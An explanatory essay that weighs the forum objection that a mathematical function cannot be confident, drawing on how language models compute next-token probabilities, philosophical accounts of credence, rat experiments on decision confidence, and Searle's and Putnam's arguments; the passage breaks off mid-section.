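# Can a language model be confident? How to judge the claim that a mathematical function cannot

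## The claim, and how a language model produces its next word

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. Researchers who test chatbots often describe them as confident, unsure or overconfident, as they would describe people, and some readers doubt that such words can be true of a program.

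In July 2025 psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University reported one such test in the journal *Memory & Cognition*. They asked people and four chatbots to estimate their own performance at trivia and similar tasks. Both groups overestimated their performance, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards, according to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's announcement of the study. Pro@programming.dev posted it under the same headline on Lemmy, a discussion forum, where an anonymous commenter asked why anyone would research the confidence of predictive text. "Confidence is not an attribute of a math function," the commenter wrote, and likened the study to proving that a phone's predictive text has confidence in its suggestions.

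This is a forum comment, not a scholarly source, but it deserves an answer because it states a common objection briefly. In the same thread, kureta@lemmy.ml wrote that words like "overconfident" are "not even applicable to these pieces of software", and academics have raised the worry with more care. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, concede that talk of a model's degrees of confidence may be "complete bunkum", although they argue that such states plausibly exist. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) replies to a family of arguments meant to debunk claims that language models have minds. Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the Carnegie Mellon psychologists, paused at the word "experience" in an interview for the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs* and said he did not know whether language models have experience as humans do.

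### Three claims in one thread

The Lemmy thread mixes a claim about concepts, a comparison between two machines, and a claim about what happens inside one of them, and each needs a separate test.

The conceptual claim is that a function is the wrong sort of thing to be confident, much as the number seven is the wrong sort of thing to be heavy. As an argument it looks like this:

1. A language model is a mathematical function.
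2. No mathematical function can be confident.
3. Therefore no language model can be confident.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 has respectable support from Keeling and Street, who write that "language models are functions" from sequences of text to probabilities. But they add that a *large* language model is a neural network that instantiates such a function. The commenter asserted premise 2 without defending it.

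The conclusion also has two readings: "the chatbot is confident" is either false or meaningless. kureta@lemmy.ml seems to have meant the second in writing that such talk "doesn't even make sense". But if the sentence is meaningless, so is its denial, and people who take this reading cannot also claim to have discovered that chatbots lack confidence.

No quiz result can refute premise 2. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), a paper on whether models can reason about other people's beliefs, calls this type of position "axiomatic rejection": denying in advance that a language model can have a certain ability, because of what the model is made of or how it is placed in the world. The paper contrasts this with a "duck test" view, on which a system that performs as if it had the ability should be credited with it. Someone who holds the first view can keep it despite a better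 score without being irrational, so the argument has to be about the concept of confidence.

The comparison with a phone keyboard is a separate claim, and it could be wrong even if the conceptual claim is right. A chatbot and a keyboard might differ enormously and still both be incapable of confidence because both are functions. Testing the comparison requires finding out what the two programs share, how they differ, and whether any of the differences bears on confidence.

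The empirical claim, from another comment in the thread, is that the model is "not assessing validity of results" and only predicts an answer from earlier inputs. This would be false, however we define "confidence", if some quantity inside the model differed reliably between the questions it goes on to answer correctly and the ones it gets wrong, and if that quantity affected what the model wrote. The commenter also assumes that a program can't both predict and assess, but it might predict the next word better by keeping track of which answers are likely to be right.

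People most often go wrong here by answering one claim with evidence or arguments about another. For example, someone responds to a measurement by saying "but it's only a function", or responds to the argument about functions with a table of accuracy scores. In both cases, the two sides can argue for a long time without disagreeing about anything.

### From text to a next token

All three claims depend on what the program does, and its basic procedure is undisputed. The program first cuts text into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In English most tokens are whole words, but the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers becomes 27 tokens in an example from Jurafsky and Martin's university textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). Every token in the model's vocabulary has an ID number, so the network's input is a list of numbers.

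The network turns each ID into a vector, a list of numbers that represents a position in a space where tokens from similar contexts lie close together. It then passes the vectors through a series of blocks. Each block recalculates every token's vector using other tokens in the text, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". A final layer converts the result into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

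Logits are awkward to use directly because they have no fixed scale. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, raising e (about 2.718) to those powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

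The formula depends only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three probabilities. The probabilities always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, whatever the input, so a model produces them for gibberish just as it does for a question about geography. Producing a probability therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is confident of anything.

It is also unclear what the number is a probability *of*. On its face, it is the probability of the next token. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, uses the example of a model that gives a high probability to "Burundi" after the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is". He argues that knowing this word is likely to come next is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and that confusing the two is "a profound category mistake". This is the most careful version of the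 forum objection, and it is narrower because Shanahan applies it only to the bare model. He sees no category error in the idea that the whole dialogue system around the model has beliefs, though he thinks a simple question-answering system has none.

Once the probabilities are there, a further step has to pick a token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. It gives the same text every time, and Jurafsky and Martin describe that text as generic and often repetitive. The usual alternative is sampling, a lottery in which each token's chance of winning equals its probability. In their simplified example, the words "So long and thanks for" lead to "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. Greedy decoding would produce "all" on every run, while sampling would produce "the" about one time in three. (In practice engineers usually reshape the probabilities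 first, for instance with a setting called temperature.)

A chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions even though the model and its probabilities are exactly the same. The difference may come entirely from the random selection of words.

The program then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the whole calculation again. Keeling and Street illustrate this with the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The first pass may produce "David", and the next pass, which runs on the question plus "David", may produce "Fincher". An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred passes, and every pass after the first takes the model's earlier output as part of its input.

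The loop produces everything a chatbot writes, including any remark about how sure it is. If a chatbot writes "I am 90% sure", the "90" came out of the same procedure as "David" did. The model's probability for the token "Fincher" is a separate number that does not appear in the text, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that it matches the stated 90%.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. Keeling and Street give the example of fifty words at 0.8 each, which together have a probability of about 0.000014. Because a sentence can be worded in many ways, any particular wording is improbable, and this low probability is not a sign of doubt.

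### Where the probabilities come from

The calculation depends on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Before training, the parameters are arbitrary and so are the probabilities.

Initial training, or pretraining, sets the parameters by having the model predict each next token in an enormous amount of existing text. (Llama's makers used over 15 trillion tokens.) At each position, the model produces its probabilities. The training program then computes a penalty, the loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the toy example, the loss is about 0.41 if that token was the one at 0.67, and about 2.41 if it was the one at 0.09. An algorithm then makes a small change to each parameter to reduce the loss, and the process repeats. Nobody has to label the answers, since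 the text supplies them. After enough repetitions, the model's probabilities come close to the frequencies with which tokens follow one another in the training text.

That loss does not measure truth, so a falsehood that people often write is as good a target as a fact. But much text is hard to predict without some grasp of facts. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The square root of 4 is", with the last word missing, and credit this kind of prediction with teaching models arithmetic and facts about the world. The loss defines what training rewards, but we can't tell from it what the network learned to compute to earn that reward.

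Shanahan would disagree with that last step. He holds that the mechanisms a bare model uses to predict words cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether the words are true, because the model has no access to an outside reality to check them against. This disagreement is about the empirical claim, and experiments can settle part of it. Researchers can look inside a network for something that differs between true and false statements. If they find it, the remaining question is whether "sensitive to truth" is a fair name for it.

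Post-training follows pretraining and turns the text predictor into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe it in stages. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model with the same loss as in pretraining, but on a collection of requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, raters (usually people) compare two possible continuations and mark one as accepted and the other as rejected, and training makes the model more likely to produce the accepted one. Developers may also train the model with rewards to improve its reasoning.

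The phrase "predictive text" fits a model fresh from pretraining fairly well, but it fits the finished assistant less well. The assistant still produces a probability for every possible next token. However, those probabilities also reflect what raters preferred and what earned rewards, so they no longer simply estimate how text on the web would continue. Shanahan maintains that his point survives this extra training. It may, but it then needs an argument that covers the extra training as well as pretraining.

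A language model usually runs inside other software, which inserts hidden instructions before the user's words, keeps track of whose turn it is, and may run a web search. "Language model" can mean the bare predictor or the whole conversational product. The difference matters to premise 1 because the Carnegie Mellon psychologists typed their questions into ordinary chatbot interfaces, so their finding of overconfidence is about the whole product.

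The first step in judging a statement of the form "the model is confident that p" is to settle which meaning of confidence is at issue. The second is to test the argument about functions and the comparison with a phone keyboard. The third is to examine the output probabilities, what the model writes when asked how sure it is, and whether its answers are consistent with each other. The last is to look for a confidence signal inside the model and test whether the model uses it.

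## Settle which meaning of confidence is at issue

The word "confident" has at least five meanings that matter here, and a chatbot might be confident in one sense but not in another.

- An assured tone is a quality of speech or writing. "The guide gave us directions in a confident voice" can be true of a guide who is guessing.
- A feeling of sureness is an experience. "I felt certain that I had locked the door."
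- A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually expressed as a number from 0 to 1. "I'm about 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow."
- Decision confidence is a system's estimate that its own answer or choice is correct. "She was fairly confident that she had picked the right man from the line-up."
- A confidence level is a statistician's measure of how reliable a method is. "The poll puts support at 52%, plus or minus 3 points, at a 95% confidence level."

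A confidence level is a property of a procedure. A pollster who reports 95% confidence means that if she took many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. She can report this even if she suspects that this particular poll is wrong. Confidence in this established sense is a property of something mathematical, so the forum commenter's sentence is false if taken literally. But this is only a point about wording, because people who call a chatbot overconfident are not talking about confidence levels.

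Credence and decision confidence are easy to confuse because they often have the same value. If a student has a credence of 0.7 that Canberra is the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra", her confidence in her answer will normally be 0.7 too. But if she then suspects that she ticked the wrong box, her confidence in her answer drops while her credence about Canberra stays the same. The neuroscientist Fleming holds that "propositional confidence" in one's own decisions or actions draws on both a model of the world and a model of one's own mind. Either model can be inaccurate, so someone can badly misjudge how often they are right and still have decision confidence. *Confidence and certainty* (Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs, 2016) similarly argues that confidence and certainty are different quantities in the brain's handling of probability.

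You can find out which meaning is at issue by replacing "confident" with a phrase that fits only one of them, and then asking whether the evidence is relevant to the new sentence. The Carnegie Mellon psychologists, for example, compared chatbots' estimates of their own performance with their actual performance. "The chatbots' estimates were too high" is a claim about two sets of numbers, and its truth doesn't depend on what happens inside the program.

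People often take tone as evidence of credence. When a chatbot names the wrong film director in a firm, fluent sentence, the reader concludes that it was sure. But a model that has learned to write in a firm style may produce the same sentence when it has no good basis for the answer. The opposite error is to conclude that a chatbot has no estimate of whether its answer is right because it feels nothing. Both inferences fail because the evidence would look the same if the conclusion were false.

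### Two accounts of credence

Philosophers and economists disagree about what a credence is. According to Keeling and Street, mentalists hold that credences are real psychological states that, together with utilities (how much an agent values each outcome), cause and explain what the agent does. If a woman takes an umbrella because she is 70% confident of rain and dislikes getting wet, a mentalist would say that the 70% describes something in her that helped cause the action.

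Behaviourists hold that a credence is a number we derive from an agent's choices. On this view, the woman is 70% confident of rain if her choices fit a certain pattern, and she needs no separate state that corresponds to the number. The view is common in microeconomics.

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician, proposed in 1926 that we could measure belief through bets. Take a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. A person who would buy the ticket at any price below 70 cents and sell it at any price above 70 cents has a credence of 0.7 in rain, because that is the probability at which the ticket is worth its price on average:

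0.7 × $1 + 0.3 × $0 = $0.70

Money is a crude measure, since some people dislike gambling and an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Ramsey therefore defined credence in terms of how much a person values outcomes. Suppose someone doesn't mind whether she gets outcome A for certain or takes a gamble that gives her B if it rains and C if it doesn't. Then:

credence in rain = (value of A − value of C) ÷ (value of B − value of C)

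If she values A at 7, B at 10 and C at 0, her credence is again 0.7. To get those values, Ramsey looked for a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. If she prefers B to C but doesn't mind which of them goes with heads, her credence in heads must be one half. She can then tell us which outcome she values as much as an even gamble between B and C, and that outcome lies halfway between them on her scale.

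In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage turned this approach into a general theorem. He began with a set of states of the world, such as rain and no rain, and a set of outcomes, such as getting wet. An act assigns an outcome to every state. "Leave the umbrella at home" assigns "wet" to rain and "dry with free hands" to no rain, while "take the umbrella" assigns "dry but carrying an umbrella" to both. The only information Savage needed about an agent was which acts it prefers to which. Those preferences have to satisfy several axioms, including these:

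- Reflexivity: every act is at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state makes no difference to which of them the agent prefers.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all his axioms, we can represent the agent as always choosing the act with the highest expected utility. The credences in this representation are unique, and so are the utilities except for the choice of scale, much as we can give the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

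The theorem requires a complete and orderly set of preferences over acts, including many that nobody will ever perform. It also assumes that each outcome is worth the same in every state, so we have to describe outcomes carefully (an umbrella is worth more in the rain). If these conditions hold, we can derive exact degrees of belief without asking the agent anything. But the theorem doesn't establish that the agent contains anything corresponding to those degrees, which mentalists also require.

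The axioms also rule out some agents. Suppose a man will pay 70 cents for the ticket on rain and 50 cents for another that pays $1 if it stays dry. He would spend $1.20 on two tickets that together pay exactly $1 whatever the weather. No single credence in rain fits both prices, because 0.7 and 0.5 don't add up to 1. A strict behaviourist has to say he has no precise credence in rain, whereas a mentalist can say he has one and bets badly.

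*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that the methods we use to measure a person's confidence are hard to apply to a language model. We can offer a person a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and see which they think is more likely. We can also pay people for accurate forecasts. Under one such scheme, the Brier score, a person announces a probability x and receives $1 − (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and $1 − x² if it is false. People expect to earn the most by announcing their real credence. For example, someone whose credence is 0.7 expects to earn 79 cents by announcing 0.7, but only 75 cents by announcing 0.5 or 0.9.

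A language model cannot receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt more generally that language models have preferences. They add that the models' range of behaviour is limited, which was a stronger point in 2024 than it is now that developers let models operate other software. But even with a wider range of actions to observe, we can infer an agent's credence from its choice only if we know what the agent wants from it.

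Keeling and Street conclude that researchers who attribute credences to language models have the mentalist kind in mind. On their reading, these researchers mean the same kind of state that people have, realised in a computer instead of a brain. The researchers rely on evidence such as the confidence a model reports or how often it repeats an answer, rather than on a consistent pattern of choices. They also hope to learn how the model processes a question, which they could not learn from a number derived from its choices.

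### How researchers attribute confidence to a rat

Kepecs and Mainen (2012) argue in *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals* that researchers can study confidence through behaviour, in animals trained to make decisions under uncertainty. If they are right, asking is not the only way to learn about credence and decision confidence, even if both are inner states.

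Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, trained ten rats to sort smells. A rat put its nose into a central port, sniffed a mixture of two odours, and went to the left or right port depending on which odour was stronger. If it chose correctly, a drop of water usually arrived after a delay of half a second to eight seconds. If it chose wrongly, nothing happened, and the rat had to decide when to give up and start another trial. The researchers also withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials to measure how long a rat would wait after a correct choice.

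The longer a rat waits without water, the more likely it is that its choice was wrong, and the more time it loses for other trials. Lak and colleagues used these two facts to derive the best time to wait:

waiting time = τ × ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ]

Here C is the probability that the choice was correct, τ, which was 1.5 seconds, sets how quickly the water tends to arrive, and κ is the rate of reward the rat gives up by staying. If κτ were 0.2, the rat should wait about 5.4 seconds when C is 0.9 and about 2.7 seconds when C is 0.6. When C is low enough, the rat should leave immediately.

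In their model, C depends on how far the smell seemed from an even mixture, relative to the noise in the rat's perception. If the smell seemed one standard deviation of that noise away, the choice has an 84% chance of being right. At two standard deviations, the chance is about 98%.

The model predicts that after a correct choice, the rat will wait longer if the mixture was easy, because an easy mixture usually seems far from even. Surprisingly, it also predicts that after a wrong choice, the rat will wait *less* if the mixture was easy. The rat gets an easy mixture wrong only when noise makes the smell seem to lie on the wrong side of even, and usually only slightly.

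The rats did both. Their accuracy also rose with waiting time, from chance to nearly perfect, and for the same mixture of intermediate difficulty, they were right more often on long-wait trials than on short-wait ones. In the group's earlier version of the task, from 2008, a rat could only stay or restart. *Decision making, errors, and confidence in the brain* (Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco, 2010) reports that those rats were more likely to abandon a trial if they had just chosen wrongly. *Choice difficulty and confidence in the brain* (2010) reports that they abandoned trials after wrong choices more often when the discrimination was easier, which fits the same prediction.

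Lak and colleagues then used a drug to silence part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in four rats. The rats sorted smells as well as before and waited as long on average, but their waiting time became a much poorer guide to whether they had chosen correctly. The researchers found no such effect in three other rats that had received the drug outside the target region. The groups are small, but the result suggests that the brain makes a choice and reports confidence in it by partly separate processes. The researchers couldn't tell whether the region calculates confidence or receives it from elsewhere.

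Critics offer simpler explanations for this kind of behaviour, such as that animals learn which situations bring rewards. *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans* treats waiting time as a direct reflection of the reward an animal expects, which the animals in the study learned from experience. In 2007, Crystal and a colleague reported that rats' choices to decline a test suggested they knew whether they knew the answer, but Crystal (2019) writes that models without self-knowledge have undermined the prospects for showing this. In *Beyond Stimulus Cues and Reinforcement Signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) tried to address such explanations in experiments on monkeys and humans. They postponed feedback until the end of a block of trials and rearranged its order, so that their subjects could not easily connect a reward with a particular trial.

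The waiting-time experiment is harder to explain without confidence. A rat that remembered only how often each mixture had led to a reward would wait equally long after right and wrong choices about that mixture, and these rats did not. A rat might instead remember how often a given choice had been rewarded when a smell *seemed* like this one. That would fit the results, but the rat would have learned something very close to the probability that its choice was right. Lak and colleagues similarly argue that a rat could form accurate expectations of reward in this task only by using information about confidence. A general loss of interest in the reward doesn't explain the drug's effect either, because the drug shortened waits after correct choices and lengthened them after errors.

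Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, object on different grounds. They accept that animals make flexible decisions, but deny that these decisions show metacognition, which they define as thought about one's own thought. Their main example is monkeys that can skip a difficult trial and so avoid a time-out. A monkey could do this by judging that the options in front of it are risky, without thinking about its own uncertainty. They cite an experiment they ran with colleagues, in which people did a similar skipping task and also rated their confidence in words. People's performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. Carruthers and Williams admit that this isn't conclusive, because there could be two separate kinds of metacognition.

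The dispute about metacognition matters little here. If Carruthers and Williams are right, the animal's estimate is about the world and not its own mind, but it is still an estimate of how likely a choice is to succeed, and it still guides behaviour, which is all that decision confidence requires in the sense used here. Lak and colleagues could attribute it to rats without asking whether rats feel sure, because they found a quantity that tracked correctness from trial to trial, even when the stimulus was the same, and that affected what the rats did. We can look for a quantity with both properties in a language model. The rats show that confidence does not require speech, but they don't refute the claim that no mathematical function can be confident, since someone who believes it can reply that a rat is not a function.

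### Do researchers mean it literally?

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers write that a model is "75% confident", the statement is, in general, literal. Such statements look like descriptions of fact, and researchers support them with measurements, which suggests that they think there is something to measure. Keeling and Street also consider two ways of reading the statements as shorthand and reject both. If the statements were just figures of speech, the forum objection would apply to a claim that nobody makes.

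Researchers sometimes call a model confident that a certain token comes next, but they also call models confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which is a claim about a film. This makes it less plausible that statements about a model's confidence are just shorthand for the probabilities of next tokens.

On the other reading, the statements refer to numbers that engineers find useful to extract from a model. Engineers may want these numbers to be calibrated, so that 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% are true, whether or not the numbers match any state of the model. Keeling and Street reply that many researchers want more than calibration, because they say they aim to make models honest. They quote Stephanie Lin and her co-authors, who warned in 2022 that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual" and still be dishonest in a sense. This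 warning makes sense only if the model could have confidence of its own that differs from what it reports.

The argument against the token reading does not rule it out. A researcher can give the model the text "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or False?" and find that it assigns "True" a probability of 0.75. "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" could be shorthand for this result. The statement would then be about tokens, even though the proposition it mentions is about a film. Lampinen and colleagues, whom Keeling and Street quote, write that the probability of the top answers "can be interpreted as a kind of confidence measure". This fits the token reading quite well, since they seem to be proposing a use for the word more than reporting that they have found a mental state.

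The argument from honesty is better, but it applies only to researchers who have that aim. An engineer who wants to put a warning on doubtful answers can call the number "confidence" and mean nothing more by it. Keeling and Street allow for such exceptions, and there may be more of them than their wording suggests. A reader can find out what a particular author means by asking what would make the author withdraw the statement. If the author would withdraw it on learning that the model was only imitating a careful speaker, the author means it literally.

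A statement can be meant literally and still be false, as when people say that a house is haunted. Keeling and Street themselves think the evidence that language models have credences is inconclusive.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Anyone who takes the statements literally, and takes credence to be an inner state, needs a way to recognise such a state in a model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or marks it with some level of confidence, and that the model uses to determine its output. Researchers can read every number in a language model, change some of them, and run the model again from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person.

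To find a candidate representation, researchers can train a probe, a small program that uses numbers from inside the model as it processes a statement to estimate whether the model treats the statement as true. A probe can do well for the wrong reasons, so Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees.

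Accuracy means that what the probe reads should mostly be right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes built by Azaria and Mitchell in 2023 fell short of this. The probes did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original data.

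More data can't fully solve this problem. Researchers can only check accuracy on questions with settled answers, and the true answers to those questions are usually also easy to verify online or widely believed.

Coherence means that the readings fit together. If a representation gives 0.9 to "seven is larger than two", it should not give 0.3 to "two is smaller than seven". It should also cover combinations of statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", and give the same reading when the two halves swap places. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. The negation problem is also a failure of coherence, because the readings for a statement and its denial did not fit together. Coherence alone is not enough, since a representation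 of what most Westerners believe, rather than of what is true, could also be coherent.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading should work across subjects. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative phrasings. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence that current models lack a single representation of truth.

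The use criterion requires that the model rely on the representation when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that reads a description of a rainy day and has to recommend taking an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers change the numbers that represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they mark the statement as false. If the model switches to the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. If it still recommends the umbrella, the representation has failed the test, even if a probe can read it accurately.

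The four conditions aren't equally important for every claim about confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it makes a representation useful to the people studying the model. They accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. We would hardly deny that the rats had decision confidence if we found that it worked only for smells. But use is essential to the mentalist account, which holds that credences help to cause behaviour.

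The conditions are also incomplete for claims about credence, which has to come in degrees. A representation could meet all four by sorting statements into true and false, with nothing in between. That might be enough for belief, but not for credence. A model could also meet the accuracy condition and still be overconfident, because the condition covers only questions that the model should be able to answer. The model could do well on those while assigning 95% probability to its guesses about obscure ones.

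### Which meanings survive the objection

The objection does not count against a claim about tone, or one that only compares a chatbot's estimated score with its actual score. Tone is a property of text, and a mathematical function can produce text that sounds sure of itself.

If "the chatbot is confident" means that the chatbot feels sure, the objection succeeds because quiz scores and stated percentages give us no good reason to believe it has that feeling, even though nobody has proved that functions can't feel. The chatbot could still be confident in other senses, since, as Keeling and Street point out, a person can accept that a computer has credences and deny that it has experiences.

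Behaviourist credence is hard to attribute to a language model for a different reason: we don't know whether the model has stable preferences at all. Nothing in Savage's theorem prevents a mathematical function from having the right preferences, and a program that consistently traded betting tickets on the weather could qualify. Someone who denies that a language model can be confident for lack of evidence of stable preferences is making an empirical point, and would have to change their mind if such preferences were found.

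That leaves mentalist credence and decision confidence. Both require a state inside the system that tracks how likely a statement or answer is to be right and influences what the system does. Neither definition mentions feeling, speech or a brain. To rule out both kinds of confidence without looking inside the model, the objector needs an argument that no function, or nothing that computes one, could contain such a state.

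## Test the argument that a function cannot be confident

The best argument of this kind starts from the mathematical definition of a function as a pairing of inputs with outputs. The squaring function pairs 3 with 9 and 4 with 16. It has no location, it never changes, and it doesn't do anything. A child who works out that 3 squared is 9 does something, but the pairing would be the same if nobody had ever done the calculation. Decision confidence and mentalist credence both influence what a system does. Something that does nothing can't have a state that influences what it does, so a function can't be confident in either sense. If a language model is a pairing of texts with probabilities, it can't be confident either.

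The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the term "category mistake" for treating a thing as if it belonged to the wrong type. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he described a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects another building, but the university is the way that everything he has already seen is organised. According to the objector, asking how confident a function is is a similar mistake, because a function isn't the type of thing that can be confident.

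Ryle's own account of belief helps the objector less. He held that to believe the ice is thin is largely to be disposed to skate warily, warn others and so on. Computers have dispositions too, so a follower of Ryle would have to find out what a computer is disposed to do before denying that it believes anything.

### A function and the machine that computes it

The argument is right about functions, but a physical device can do things that the function describing it cannot. For example, a thermostat might switch a boiler on below 19 degrees. We can describe it with a function that pairs every temperature below 19 with "on" and every other temperature with "off", but only the thermostat can warm a room, because it has a physical switch.

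A running chatbot is physical too. When someone types a question, chips in a data centre draw current, and billions of switches change state in an order that depends on the question. These physical events cause the answer to appear on the screen.

So the argument uses "language model" in two senses. In the premise that a language model is a function, it means a pairing of inputs with outputs. In the conclusion it has to mean the running system, because that is what the Carnegie Mellon psychologists quizzed. You can see the shift by replacing "language model" with "pairing of inputs with outputs". "No pairing of inputs with outputs can be confident" still sounds right, but "the psychologists quizzed four pairings of inputs with outputs" sounds wrong.

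The objector can repair the argument with the broader premise that nothing can be confident if a function fully describes what it does. This covers running computers, but it may also cover people. Suppose neuroscientists wrote down a function whose input was the state of a woman's brain and everything reaching her senses, and whose output was the probability of each thing she might do next. She would still be confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Similarly, Lak and his colleagues wrote a formula for how long a rat should wait for water, and the rats' behaviour broadly fitted it, but nobody would take this as evidence that the rats had no confidence.

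This reply assumes that such a function exists for a person. The assumption is modest, since a mathematical function doesn't have to be simple, or even something a computer could calculate, and it can give probabilities if behaviour is partly random. Someone who believes that the mind lies outside natural law could still reject the assumption. But their case against the chatbot would then rest on their view of human minds, and the point about functions would add nothing to it.

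### Searle's answers

A more careful objector accepts that a function might describe a brain, but says that a computer only computes, while a brain also does something else that matters. The philosopher John Searle defended a position like this for decades. He accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a biological machine, but he denied that anything thinks merely because it runs the right program.

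Searle's best-known argument is the Chinese room, from "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes against the rules and hands back other shapes, which the people outside take for a native speaker's answers. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

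Critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. The critics can say that his head now contains two systems, and that the one that speaks English has no access to what the other understands.

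To adapt the example to confidence, suppose the rules require the man to keep a tally for each possible answer, and the tally is usually high when the answer is right. If the highest tally is low, he must pass out the Chinese for "I'm not sure". The man has no opinion about any of the questions, but the tallies track whether the room's answers are right and affect what it does, which is the standard we applied to the rats. To conclude that the room has no decision confidence, we must also assume that if the man isn't confident, nothing in the room is.

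Searle would say that the tally isn't *about* anything, because the symbols mean nothing to the room. This objection is serious because a credence is always a credence in some proposition. A number might rise and fall with the truth of "Burundi is south of Rwanda" without being a degree of belief about Burundi. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes an inner state represent something, such as that it carries information about the thing or that the thing causes it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* surveys these accounts and argues that language models satisfy key conditions of each. If this is right, Searle's followers need a stricter account of representation that brains still satisfy.

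Searle added a second argument in "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?" (1990). Nothing in physics, he said, makes a particular voltage a 1 or a 0. People assign those meanings, so a machine computes only under someone's interpretation. The molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern in their movement matches the steps of a word-processing program, so we could say the wall is running it. By this argument, a person's confidence can't consist in computation, because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

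The usual answer is that the wall matches only what the program did on one occasion. In a chatbot, changing "Rwanda" to "France" in the question would have changed the voltages and then the answer. The wall has no such dependence, and whether a system has it isn't up to an observer. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought a deeper problem would remain, because we would still be choosing to treat the voltages as symbols. He may be right about the symbols, but for decision confidence it's enough that some physical state varies with the correctness of the answer and changes what the system does, whatever we call that state.

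His third argument is that a simulation is not the thing it simulates. A computer model of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and by the same reasoning a computer model of confidence isn't confident. But some simulations *are* instances of what they simulate. A program that simulates a person adding two numbers does add them, and a program that simulates a chess player can beat you. The argument therefore depends on confidence being more like rain than like addition. That could well be true of the feeling of sureness. *AI and Consciousness*, which argues that we don't know whether AI systems will be conscious, allows that experience may require biological processes that chips could never replicate. But an estimate of whether an answer is right seems more like addition, since it is useful for the same purposes however a system arrives at it.

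### Functionalism and what it leaves open

The idea that the same state of mind can exist in different materials goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. At the time, many philosophers thought that pain was a particular physical state of the brain. Putnam pointed out that an octopus can presumably feel pain although its brain is very different from ours, and that the same might be true of creatures from another planet. It would be surprising if all of them shared one physical state. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with the creature's other states.

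Money works the same way. A coin, a banknote and an entry in a bank's computer can each be ten pounds, because what makes something ten pounds is what people can do with it. Philosophers call a state multiply realisable if it can exist in different materials like this.

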